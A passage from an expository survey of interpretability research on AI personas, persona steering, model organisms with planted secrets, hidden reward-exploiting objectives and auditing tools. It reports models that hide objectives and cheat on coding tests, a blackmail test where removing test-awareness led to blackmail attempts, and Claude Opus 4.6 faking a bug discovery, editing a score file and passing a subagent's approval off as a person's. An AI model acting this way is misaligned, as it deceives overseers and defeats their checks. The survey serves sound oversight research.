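In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character. They followed the same steps for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

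1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had a language model write five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A second model judged whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't.
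4. They averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
5. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself.

The Assistant Axis is then

*v* = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully role-played characters)

Lu and colleagues also searched for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the top direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants. Its cosine similarity with *v* was above 0.71 in the middle layer. The default Assistant was very near one end of this direction but closer to the middle of the next nine. The network's representations of these characters therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

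The axis doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives harmful answers more often.

### What steering away from the Assistant brings out

Lu and colleagues had the models play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, while steering them away from the Assistant. Models usually still describe themselves as an AI in these roles. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it described itself under steering as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it described itself as "C-17", who prays to the god of the code.

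Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to invent nonhuman ones, and Llama did both about equally. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

Qwen's steered answer about a childhood in Brazil was fiction, while its unsteered answer was true. Content that appears under steering may therefore be invented rather than revealed. If a steered model said it resented its developers, researchers would need evidence that the resentment wasn't invented in the same way.

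Harmful knowledge is a better example of withheld content. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions directly, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time, but the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5% when the prompt also assigned a character likely to comply. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this rate substantially. Assigning a character doesn't add technical knowledge to the network, so any correct instructions must draw on something already in the network. But the judge rated harmfulness, not accuracy, so some of the instructions may have been wrong.

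Part of the axis exists before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models described more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical main directions in Gemma's base and post-trained versions. For that comparison, the base model was run on answers generated by the post-trained model, so the shared text may explain some of the similarity, though it doesn't explain the steering result.

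A *persona vector* represents a single trait instead of distance from the Assistant. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. A user describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and an automated procedure generates answers that show it and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers. Researchers can use the vector to steer the model or to measure how strongly the trait is present. Measuring is more useful for finding unspoken content because steering introduces the trait.

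### When the character drifts by itself

A model's character can also change without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on gradual drift over the conversation.

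To test whether drift causes bad behaviour, they developed *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* has length one and *τ* is the minimum. If an activation's position *h*·*v* is 2 and *τ* is 5, the formula adds 3*v*, raising the position to 5. It leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the character-based prompts by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary of the study), with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on these tests, so either figure may be somewhat optimistic.

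In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they had awakened Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, then drifted along the axis and told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it kept hedging, which suggests that the encouragement depended on the drift. Lu and colleagues think the encouragement was probably flattery, and the result doesn't show that Qwen had privately believed the user's theory from the start.

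In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in real programming sessions. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, one model said it had no preferences when asked about its favourite programming language, but after the session it chose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely answers keep to the usual assistant style, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a real session.

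This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that programming keeps models close to the Assistant. But Lu and colleagues used far shorter conversations than the 1,242-turn main session in *ContextEcho*, and they measured activations instead of the style of answers.

The model may have had a preference for Python that it normally denies, or it may have picked Python to suit an informal context. Shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the style about as much, so the effect didn't depend on the particular history. Ding and colleagues measured only behaviour and don't assume that a hidden persona changed. The evidence for a stable preference would be stronger if the model chose Python across many sessions and wordings, including sessions that used other languages.

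### Whether the network believes what the character says

The main objection to using personas as a measuring instrument is that the model may invent its answers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested what happens inside a model when its character asserts something false. They used 15 personas from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each persona, they wrote some false statements it would have believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through the "luminiferous aether", and others it would have rejected.

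The researchers then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and scaled the probes' outputs so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. They also tested how firmly the models held the false claims. In one test, they made the model state a claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

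With system prompts, the models gave the persona's identity in every answer to questions about who they were, but prompting barely changed the probe readings. The table shows the results for three kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
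| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a written description of a character's voice and worldview, and instils that character more thoroughly than example answers do. Training on bad medical advice made the model malicious in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment* that training on insecure code also produces. The probe result for that model comes from false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two percentages also cover milder subjects.

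Ordinary role-play changes what a model writes much more than what it represents as true. When challenged, the models trained on 300 answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character. A persona's confident assertion is therefore poor evidence of what the model represents as true, but deeper training can change both what the model writes and what it represents as true.

The probe probably responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds. After training on the 300 answers, the falsehoods that the persona would have believed scored 0.43, up only 0.05, so they must have scored nearly 0.4 beforehand. Role-play also affected the scores, lowering them less for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for ones it would have rejected. The 0.12 for Open Character Training matches a figure for layer 30, where a truth probe trained on plain text did no better than chance in the chat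 format. At layer 56, where the probe did work, the corresponding shift relative to the matched falsehoods was 0.20. The study changed personas through prompts and training, and steering along the Assistant Axis might affect the probes differently.

### Preferences change with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemma 3 27B to choose one of two tasks and used its choices to give each task a preference score. They trained a probe on only the default Assistant to predict these scores from activations, then applied it to other personas.

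The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics for the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for an evil persona. Scores from a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text didn't reverse, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the change. Adding the probe's direction to the first task and subtracting it from the second, at varying strengths, raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

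The direction seems to represent what the current character favours, though imperfectly. Its predictions for the evil persona correlated at only 0.24 with that persona's choices. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character is active, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them all. They found no clear evidence of such preferences.

Persona steering can reveal only a limited amount about attitudes. If an evil character welcomes a harmful task, the network may represent the task favourably at that moment, but the preference probably came with the character and was not necessarily one the Assistant had been hiding.

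### How much of the Assistant remains in a role

The Assistant persona may also stay active during role-play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared features of Gemma 3 4B when it spoke as itself, when it played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and when it wrote stories. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. With one exception, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of the stories. The role-play result fits the J-lens results in which Claude represented "disclaimer" and "fictional" while playing a part.

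However, the comparison with stories isn't quite fair, because the user expressed an emotion to the model in the other two settings but asked for a story in the third. A feature for comforting the user would likely be less active there, whoever was speaking. Steering provides stronger evidence, because strengthening most of the trait features changed the role-played characters but not the story characters. So if the Assistant stays silent about something in every assigned role, researchers could also ask for a story in which a character faces the same situation.

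### Which texts the Assistant claims as its own

Researchers can also find out whose content a persona produces by asking the Assistant whether it wrote the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct summarise 30 news articles in the voices of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries, either as the Assistant or as one of the personas, and answered whether it or someone else had written them.

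Answering as the Assistant, the model gave a probability of about 0.85 that it had written the Assistant's summaries, 0.89 for the librarian persona's and 0.05 for the pirate persona's, although the same network had written all of them. The further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text (correlation −0.88). The Assistant also claimed summaries by the base model, so it seems to judge whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did.

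The personas' own judgements show that the Assistant has a special role. G. compared several explanations based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. For personas far from the Assistant, the best predictor of whether persona *e* would claim a text was

H(text | Assistant) − H(text | *e*)

where H is the average entropy while the model reads the text as that character. A pirate is more likely to claim a text that is easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant. When G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 personas, the Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. This is a correlation, and G. did not find the mechanism behind it.

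*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a companion study, found that Llama's entropy was lowest when the default Assistant read text it had written itself. This pattern was much weaker in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to do more than select one of many equal characters, which complicates the persona selection model.

The recognition study has an important limitation as a measure of the expression gap. Every persona summarised the same articles, so the Assistant was rejecting the pirate's voice, not its opinions. The Assistant may still share a view that it disowns when another persona expresses it. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing personas whose texts the Assistant tends to claim as its own, such as a librarian or a professor. A suspicion in a professor's answers is harder to dismiss as role-play than one that appears only in a pirate's.

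### Characters that remain after post-training

A model can still represent a character that almost never appears in its output. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o before and after training on narrow sets of bad answers, such as wrong advice about health or car maintenance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the relevant representations to form during pre-training.

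The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the bad training, tested the top 1,000 by steering, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers. The strongest was the feature for morally questionable characters that Marks and colleagues cite, which the study calls the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed malice in the models given the bad training. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers referred to such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

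The bad training seems to have strengthened a character that GPT-4o had already learned. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress it again, removing nearly all the malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code. The ordinary GPT-4o, like OLMo with its direction for evil, can portray a villain without its Assistant hiding any malice.

Another result is closer to an expression gap. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the models scored 0% on the test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared once bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers did not steer the models in this comparison, so they had not added the feature's activity themselves. But the test had only 44 prompts and could have missed rare malicious answers.

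### A protocol for persona steering

Steering towards an existing character needs no new training, unlike methods that train an alternate personality to disclose what the Assistant leaves out. But it needs several controls to support a claim about withheld content, for example that the Assistant notices forged documents without saying so.

1. **Use matched inputs.** They should give the model forged and genuine versions of each document, with the same question. A suspicious character might call everything a forgery.
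2. **Try several personas.** Some should be close to the Assistant, such as an auditor or a professor, and some further away. The name of a role is an unreliable guide to its effect. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced flattery in Gemma 2 27B by steering towards a scientist, but in Qwen 3 32B they had to steer away from one.
3. **Set the strength on separate prompts and check coherence.** Steering too hard breaks the model. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiments, Qwen began repeating "the truth that is the truth" when they steered it strongly towards a pacifist. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
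4. **Compare with random directions.** These should have the same strength and apply to the same layer and tokens. Kelkar and colleagues used ten. On Gemma, the random directions barely affected flattery, and the effects of three critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger. On Qwen, random directions also reduced flattery, and the same roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations ahead, so part of their effect may have come from disturbing the model at all.
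5. **Check against a probe on the unsteered model.** The probe should flag the same documents that the steered character calls forged.

One way to score the result is

release = (*F*_steered − *G*_steered) − (*F*_default − *G*_default)

where *F* is the share of forged documents that the model calls forged and *G* is the share of genuine ones. Suppose the default Assistant mentions forgery for 5% of forged documents and 1% of genuine ones. If an auditor persona raises these rates to 60% and 12%, the release is 44 points. If a paranoid persona raises them to 90% and 85%, the release is only 1 point, although this persona mentions forgery far more often.

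Even a release of 44 points doesn't prove that the network had already detected the forgeries under the Assistant persona. An auditor persona might make the network check documents more closely and detect forgeries it would otherwise have missed. The probe therefore has to read the unsteered activations. If it flags the same documents there, the network had probably detected the forgeries before the persona changed.

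When a persona expresses an attitude, researchers have no genuine version of that attitude to compare it with. They can instead check whether several personas close to the Assistant express the same preference, and whether a probe on the unsteered Assistant ranks the options in line with that preference.

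## Testing the methods on models with planted secrets

A probe and a steered persona can both wrongly indicate that the Assistant suspects a forgery, and researchers have no independent record of what an ordinary model suspects to check them against. They therefore also test their methods on *model organisms*, models they train to have a known secret or flaw. Because they know the secret, they can count how often a method finds it, and they can count false alarms by running the method on a version of the model without the secret.

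### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret.

- One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word itself is absent from the training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.
- Another follows an instruction hidden in the user's message in Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. It may answer as a telegram, for example, but won't reveal the instruction.
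- The last answers as though the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man). Asked how much iron the user needs, it gives the recommended intake for women, but it denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets, since otherwise a failed search could mean there was nothing to find. They asked the first model for a hint about a word of its choice, and a judge rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. They gave the second model encoded instructions that were not in its training data. The third answered 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. All three did far better than the original models, and about as well as the originals did with the secret written in the prompt.

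A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt and one response, and sometimes extra evidence from one of the methods. The table shows its scores when the prompt pressed the audited model to reveal its secret. The instruction scores rate, from 0 to 100, how close the best of five guesses came. For gender, random guessing would be right half the time.

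| Evidence for the auditor | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| Response with a prefilled opening | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The last two methods use only the model's text. In the first, researchers write the opening of the response, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the second, the model continues a user message that begins "Yes, it's:". For the instruction and the gender, both methods worked much better than reading activations, probably because training had taught only the Assistant to keep the secret, and only when it chose its own opening words.

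Reading activations was much more useful for finding the secret word when the user only asked for hints. The auditor then named the word 42% of the time from the transcript alone and about 84% of the time with the logit lens. With logit lens output from the original model, it scored only 19%, so the improvement came from the planted secret. But no method of reading activations was best for every secret. Sparse autoencoder descriptions raised the score for gender from 52% to 85% but slightly lowered the score for the instruction. Someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

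The logit lens score for the secret word fell from 84% to 4% when the prompt was a direct demand for it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without retrieving the word, so its activations often don't contain it. Researchers who measure the expression gap by reading activations only during a refusal could therefore miss something that the network represents whenever it is relevant. Prefilled openings failed on this model because training had suppressed the English word itself. Asking for the word in another language worked noticeably better.

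### A hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model with a more complicated secret. Preference training often uses a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human raters. Their model learned from invented documents that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective.

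The J-lens also finds traces of the planted objective. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers applied the lens at the start of the model organism's replies and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. Both appeared consistently, even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a baseline model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the model organism.

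The comparison with the baseline is good evidence that the words come from the planted objective, but the researchers knew the secret when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen those words in a list dominated by others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might well have ignored them.

The same study examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" still appeared in the J-lens after safety training. Half of the 40 coding requests mentioned no tests, so the model had nothing to cheat on. One asked only for a function to check credit card numbers. The safety-trained model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent, so the remaining signal matched a real problem that chat tests would not have revealed.

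The lens showed no such signal on prompts unrelated to coding at any stage of training, so an auditor would have had to test coding prompts to find it. The words were already common before the model had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the text it was trained on, and their frequency is a poor guide to how often the model will cheat.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in sentences, in a full audit of the hidden-objective model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if it established that the model represented its odd habits as matching documented reward-model biases. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical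 success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an NLA description that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

Agents that could search only the pre-training data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and NLAs didn't help them. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse because they mostly looked there, but NLAs improved their results. Searching training data is therefore very effective when an auditor looks in the right place, but a naturally acquired objective may have no documents that describe it.

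Two choices may have helped the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already held information about the invented study. It may have detected the chocolate recipe in the activations and supplied the explanation from its own weights. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers could present information from their own weights as the target's. Applying the same verbalizer to activations from a model without the objective would help test this.

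### Training a second personality to report on the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained models to review their own answers as a second personality. They added a small set of weights, called an adapter, that stays off while the Assistant answers. They then switch the adapter on and insert a marker and an instruction to review the answer honestly. The second personality writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The researchers don't show this review to the Assistant, so the second personality can't influence its answers.

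A training method like this could easily produce what *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls a human simulator, which reports only what an outside reader would believe. To make this less likely, Dietz and colleagues had each model answer the same task under two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both prompts and both answers, then wrote the review that the second personality learned to imitate. The reviewer therefore had evidence about why the model answered as it did, which someone reading only one answer would lack.

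They tested the method on a copy of the hidden-objective model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Half the answers it reviewed exploited one of the invented biases.

| Reviewer | Biased answers failed | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Second personality, original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% |

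The 0% is by design, because the model's makers had trained it never to admit the behaviour. Ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison, and it identified almost half of the biased answers from the text alone. The second personality identified nearly all of them, and its reviews sometimes named the invented study, which Llama had no information about. Overall accuracy was also 96% when the researchers trained the adapter on the hidden-objective model's own answers and left out every topic related to exploiting rewards.

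The result shows that the network holds knowledge of the biases and can describe them. It is weaker evidence about what the network represented while writing a particular answer. In the most accurate version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the conversation, which changes the activations. When the original activations were kept, overall accuracy dropped from 96% to about 85%. The second personality may notice chocolate in a finished recipe and remember that reward models supposedly score it highly. Researchers could check this by having it review another model's recipes that contain chocolate.

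Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge in Gemma 3 12B by pairing answers with the wrong system prompts. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a second personality trained on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on answers from Qwen. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's actual reasoning. The estimate is rough because the two sets of training data may also differ in other ways.

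False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use, where bad answers are presumably rare. If one answer in 100 exploited a bias, the share of "fail" verdicts that were correct would be

(0.01 × 0.966) / (0.01 × 0.966 + 0.99 × 0.047) ≈ 17%

The method generalised better than a linear probe. On topics outside the training data, it was right 90.6% of the time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 81.0% for the probe. The exception was made-up statistics, which the second personality detected very badly unless it had trained on examples of them. Perhaps a model that invents a figure doesn't represent it as false, so the second personality has nothing to disclose. The second personality can also be manipulated into passing harmful answers. An automated attacker that targeted its review needed about four attempts on average, although adding a single sentence made Qwen's reviews withstand 50 attempts.

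### How the training method affects the results

Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary models. Researchers usually plant a secret by briefly training a model on one subject, which can change its activations strongly and unusually consistently. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, and reading activations worked unrealistically well on the word model. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated material as secret-related material.

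*AuditBench* shows how much the training method matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to teach each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The stricter method also penalised past confessions. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

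With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the organism to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

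Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Steering towards honesty lowered its overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems in this model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

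Some of these differences could arise because certain training methods produce stronger behaviour, which is easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They used seven methods to plant each of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The organisms still differed greatly in how easily they could be read with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens. No standard training method consistently produced the organisms that were easiest or hardest to read.

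In the most realistic of the seven training methods, Szablewski and colleagues changed part of the original preference data so that the model picked up the quirk during its normal post-training, rather than adding the quirk to a finished model. This often made the quirk harder for the tools to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another quirky model's answers. The tools tended to find less when the training more closely resembled ordinary development, which is worrying. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in larger ones.

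Planting a secret can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 organisms that each followed a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. The organisms' general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. Retraining them with the same rules, using preferences between answers, restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens's usefulness to an auditor looking for the rule tended to improve most where general ability recovered most. Among 19 of the quirky models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

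Their remedy is to average an organism's weights with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)·*W*_original + *q*·*W*_organism

A smaller *q* gives a more natural model but a weaker secret, so researchers have to find a value that keeps the model natural and the secret intact. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the organism shows the planted behaviour, its general ability, and how closely its reasoning and activations resemble the original model's. A single detection rate is hard to interpret without this information, because a narrow secret can inflate it and a damaged model can lower it.

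### Withheld facts in censored models

Some models allow a more natural test because their developers trained them to withhold information on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and researchers can check that information elsewhere. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They took more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers and had a different model verify them.

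Of the two Qwen3 models tested in detail, the smaller, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly stated 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After further training on examples of honesty, it stated 73%. Those examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have held most of these facts. The increase of 47 points is a rough lower bound on the share of facts it held but did not state before the training.

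Some methods that worked on planted secrets also worked here.

| Method | Planted secrets | Censored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a prefilled text | very effective for two of three secrets | among the most effective |
| Writing the user's next message | the most effective on direct questions | worse than asking normally |
| Sparse autoencoders | helped with all three secrets, but with the word only in ordinary conversation | no clear benefit |

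The reversal for the user's message occurred because the smaller model tended to stop writing too early, while the larger one, Qwen3-32B, completed the message and then wrote an Assistant reply, which was still censored. The most effective continuation left out the chat format. It presented a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" avoided the question, then let the model write what an "Unbiased AI" would say. This also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

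Examples of truthful answers placed before the question also helped, but so did examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness. Filling the context may therefore work mainly by disrupting the censorship. This hardly matters for measuring the gap, since the model states the facts either way, but it means that more candid answers are poor evidence that a model has become more honest.

The censored models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it nearly as well as the uncensored one did. Linear probes did almost as well on the smaller model, although they were trained on data unrelated to the censored topics, in which identical statements were paired with instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate. The smaller model did much worse when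 the researchers asked whether its own last answer had been inaccurate, saying yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

The questions somewhat favoured these methods, because the researchers preferred ones that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Facts that a model never reveals may be harder to recover. Nobody planted these secrets for an experiment, but developers still trained the models to withhold them. If no training taught the Assistant to hide its suspicion of being tested, however, a prefilled opening or a second personality may have no concealment to overcome, and a direct question could reveal much of what it suspects. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rarely mentioned being tested but recognised nearly half of its evaluations when asked.

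## Whether the gap is a risk or a buffer

Suppose researchers show that a model represents a prompt as a likely test but doesn't mention this in its output. There are three broad views on whether this gap is a problem. The first is that unspoken content can steer a model's behaviour without its supervisors noticing. The second is that a good assistant has to represent many things it shouldn't say, so the gap is often a sign that training worked. The third is that much of the gap is measurement error or content that has no effect.

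### Good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test

The clearest evidence for the first view comes from a blackmail test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model recognised the situation as staged.

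To test whether this recognition affected the model's choices, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments that express it, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simul". They removed the J-lens directions for all 28 from the middle layers, at every token, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
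| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The unmodified model typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics". With the directions removed, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the large majority it still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Suspecting a test was therefore only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But a developer who saw only the unmodified model's blackmail rate of zero would have overestimated how well the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

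A reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper suggested a less interesting explanation for the increase in blackmail, which is that removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. When a model writes "this is a test" in its reasoning, that sentence affects what it does next. The ablation may therefore have increased blackmail by keeping the sentence out of the reasoning, whether or not it reduced the underlying suspicion. The reviewer still expects that suppressing the suspicion itself had some effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

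The published figures allow a rough check. About 52 of the 180 unmodified runs didn't mention a test. If leaving out the sentence were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated rate of 7%, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be

(1 − 0.072)⁵² ≈ 2%

This supports the reviewer's guess only weakly. The runs share six prompts, so they aren't independent, and the runs that don't mention a test may also differ from the rest in other ways. In a cleaner experiment, researchers could leave the activations alone, regenerate any sentence of reasoning that mentions a test, and count the blackmail attempts.

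The experiment also provides only limited evidence about unspoken content, since the unmodified model usually stated its suspicion in its reasoning. The more worrying cases are evaluations in which, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test. If its behaviour depends on that belief, as Sonnet's partly did, someone reading the transcripts would get no warning.

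### Deception that the model's words don't flag

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 provides examples from outside the blackmail scenario. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the verb "add", before any word connected with deception had appeared in the model's own text. In another session, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In a third, the model had a subordinate AI agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

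An attentive reader could have found some of this in the transcript, which shows the edit to the score file. The lens adds evidence about how the model represented the action while carrying it out, which helps distinguish a deliberate fabrication from a confused attempt at the task. This evidence can mislead. In a fourth case, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, but the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong output had arrived. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

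The lens might miss some bad plans. Well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, and training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic too.

### More reasoning off the page

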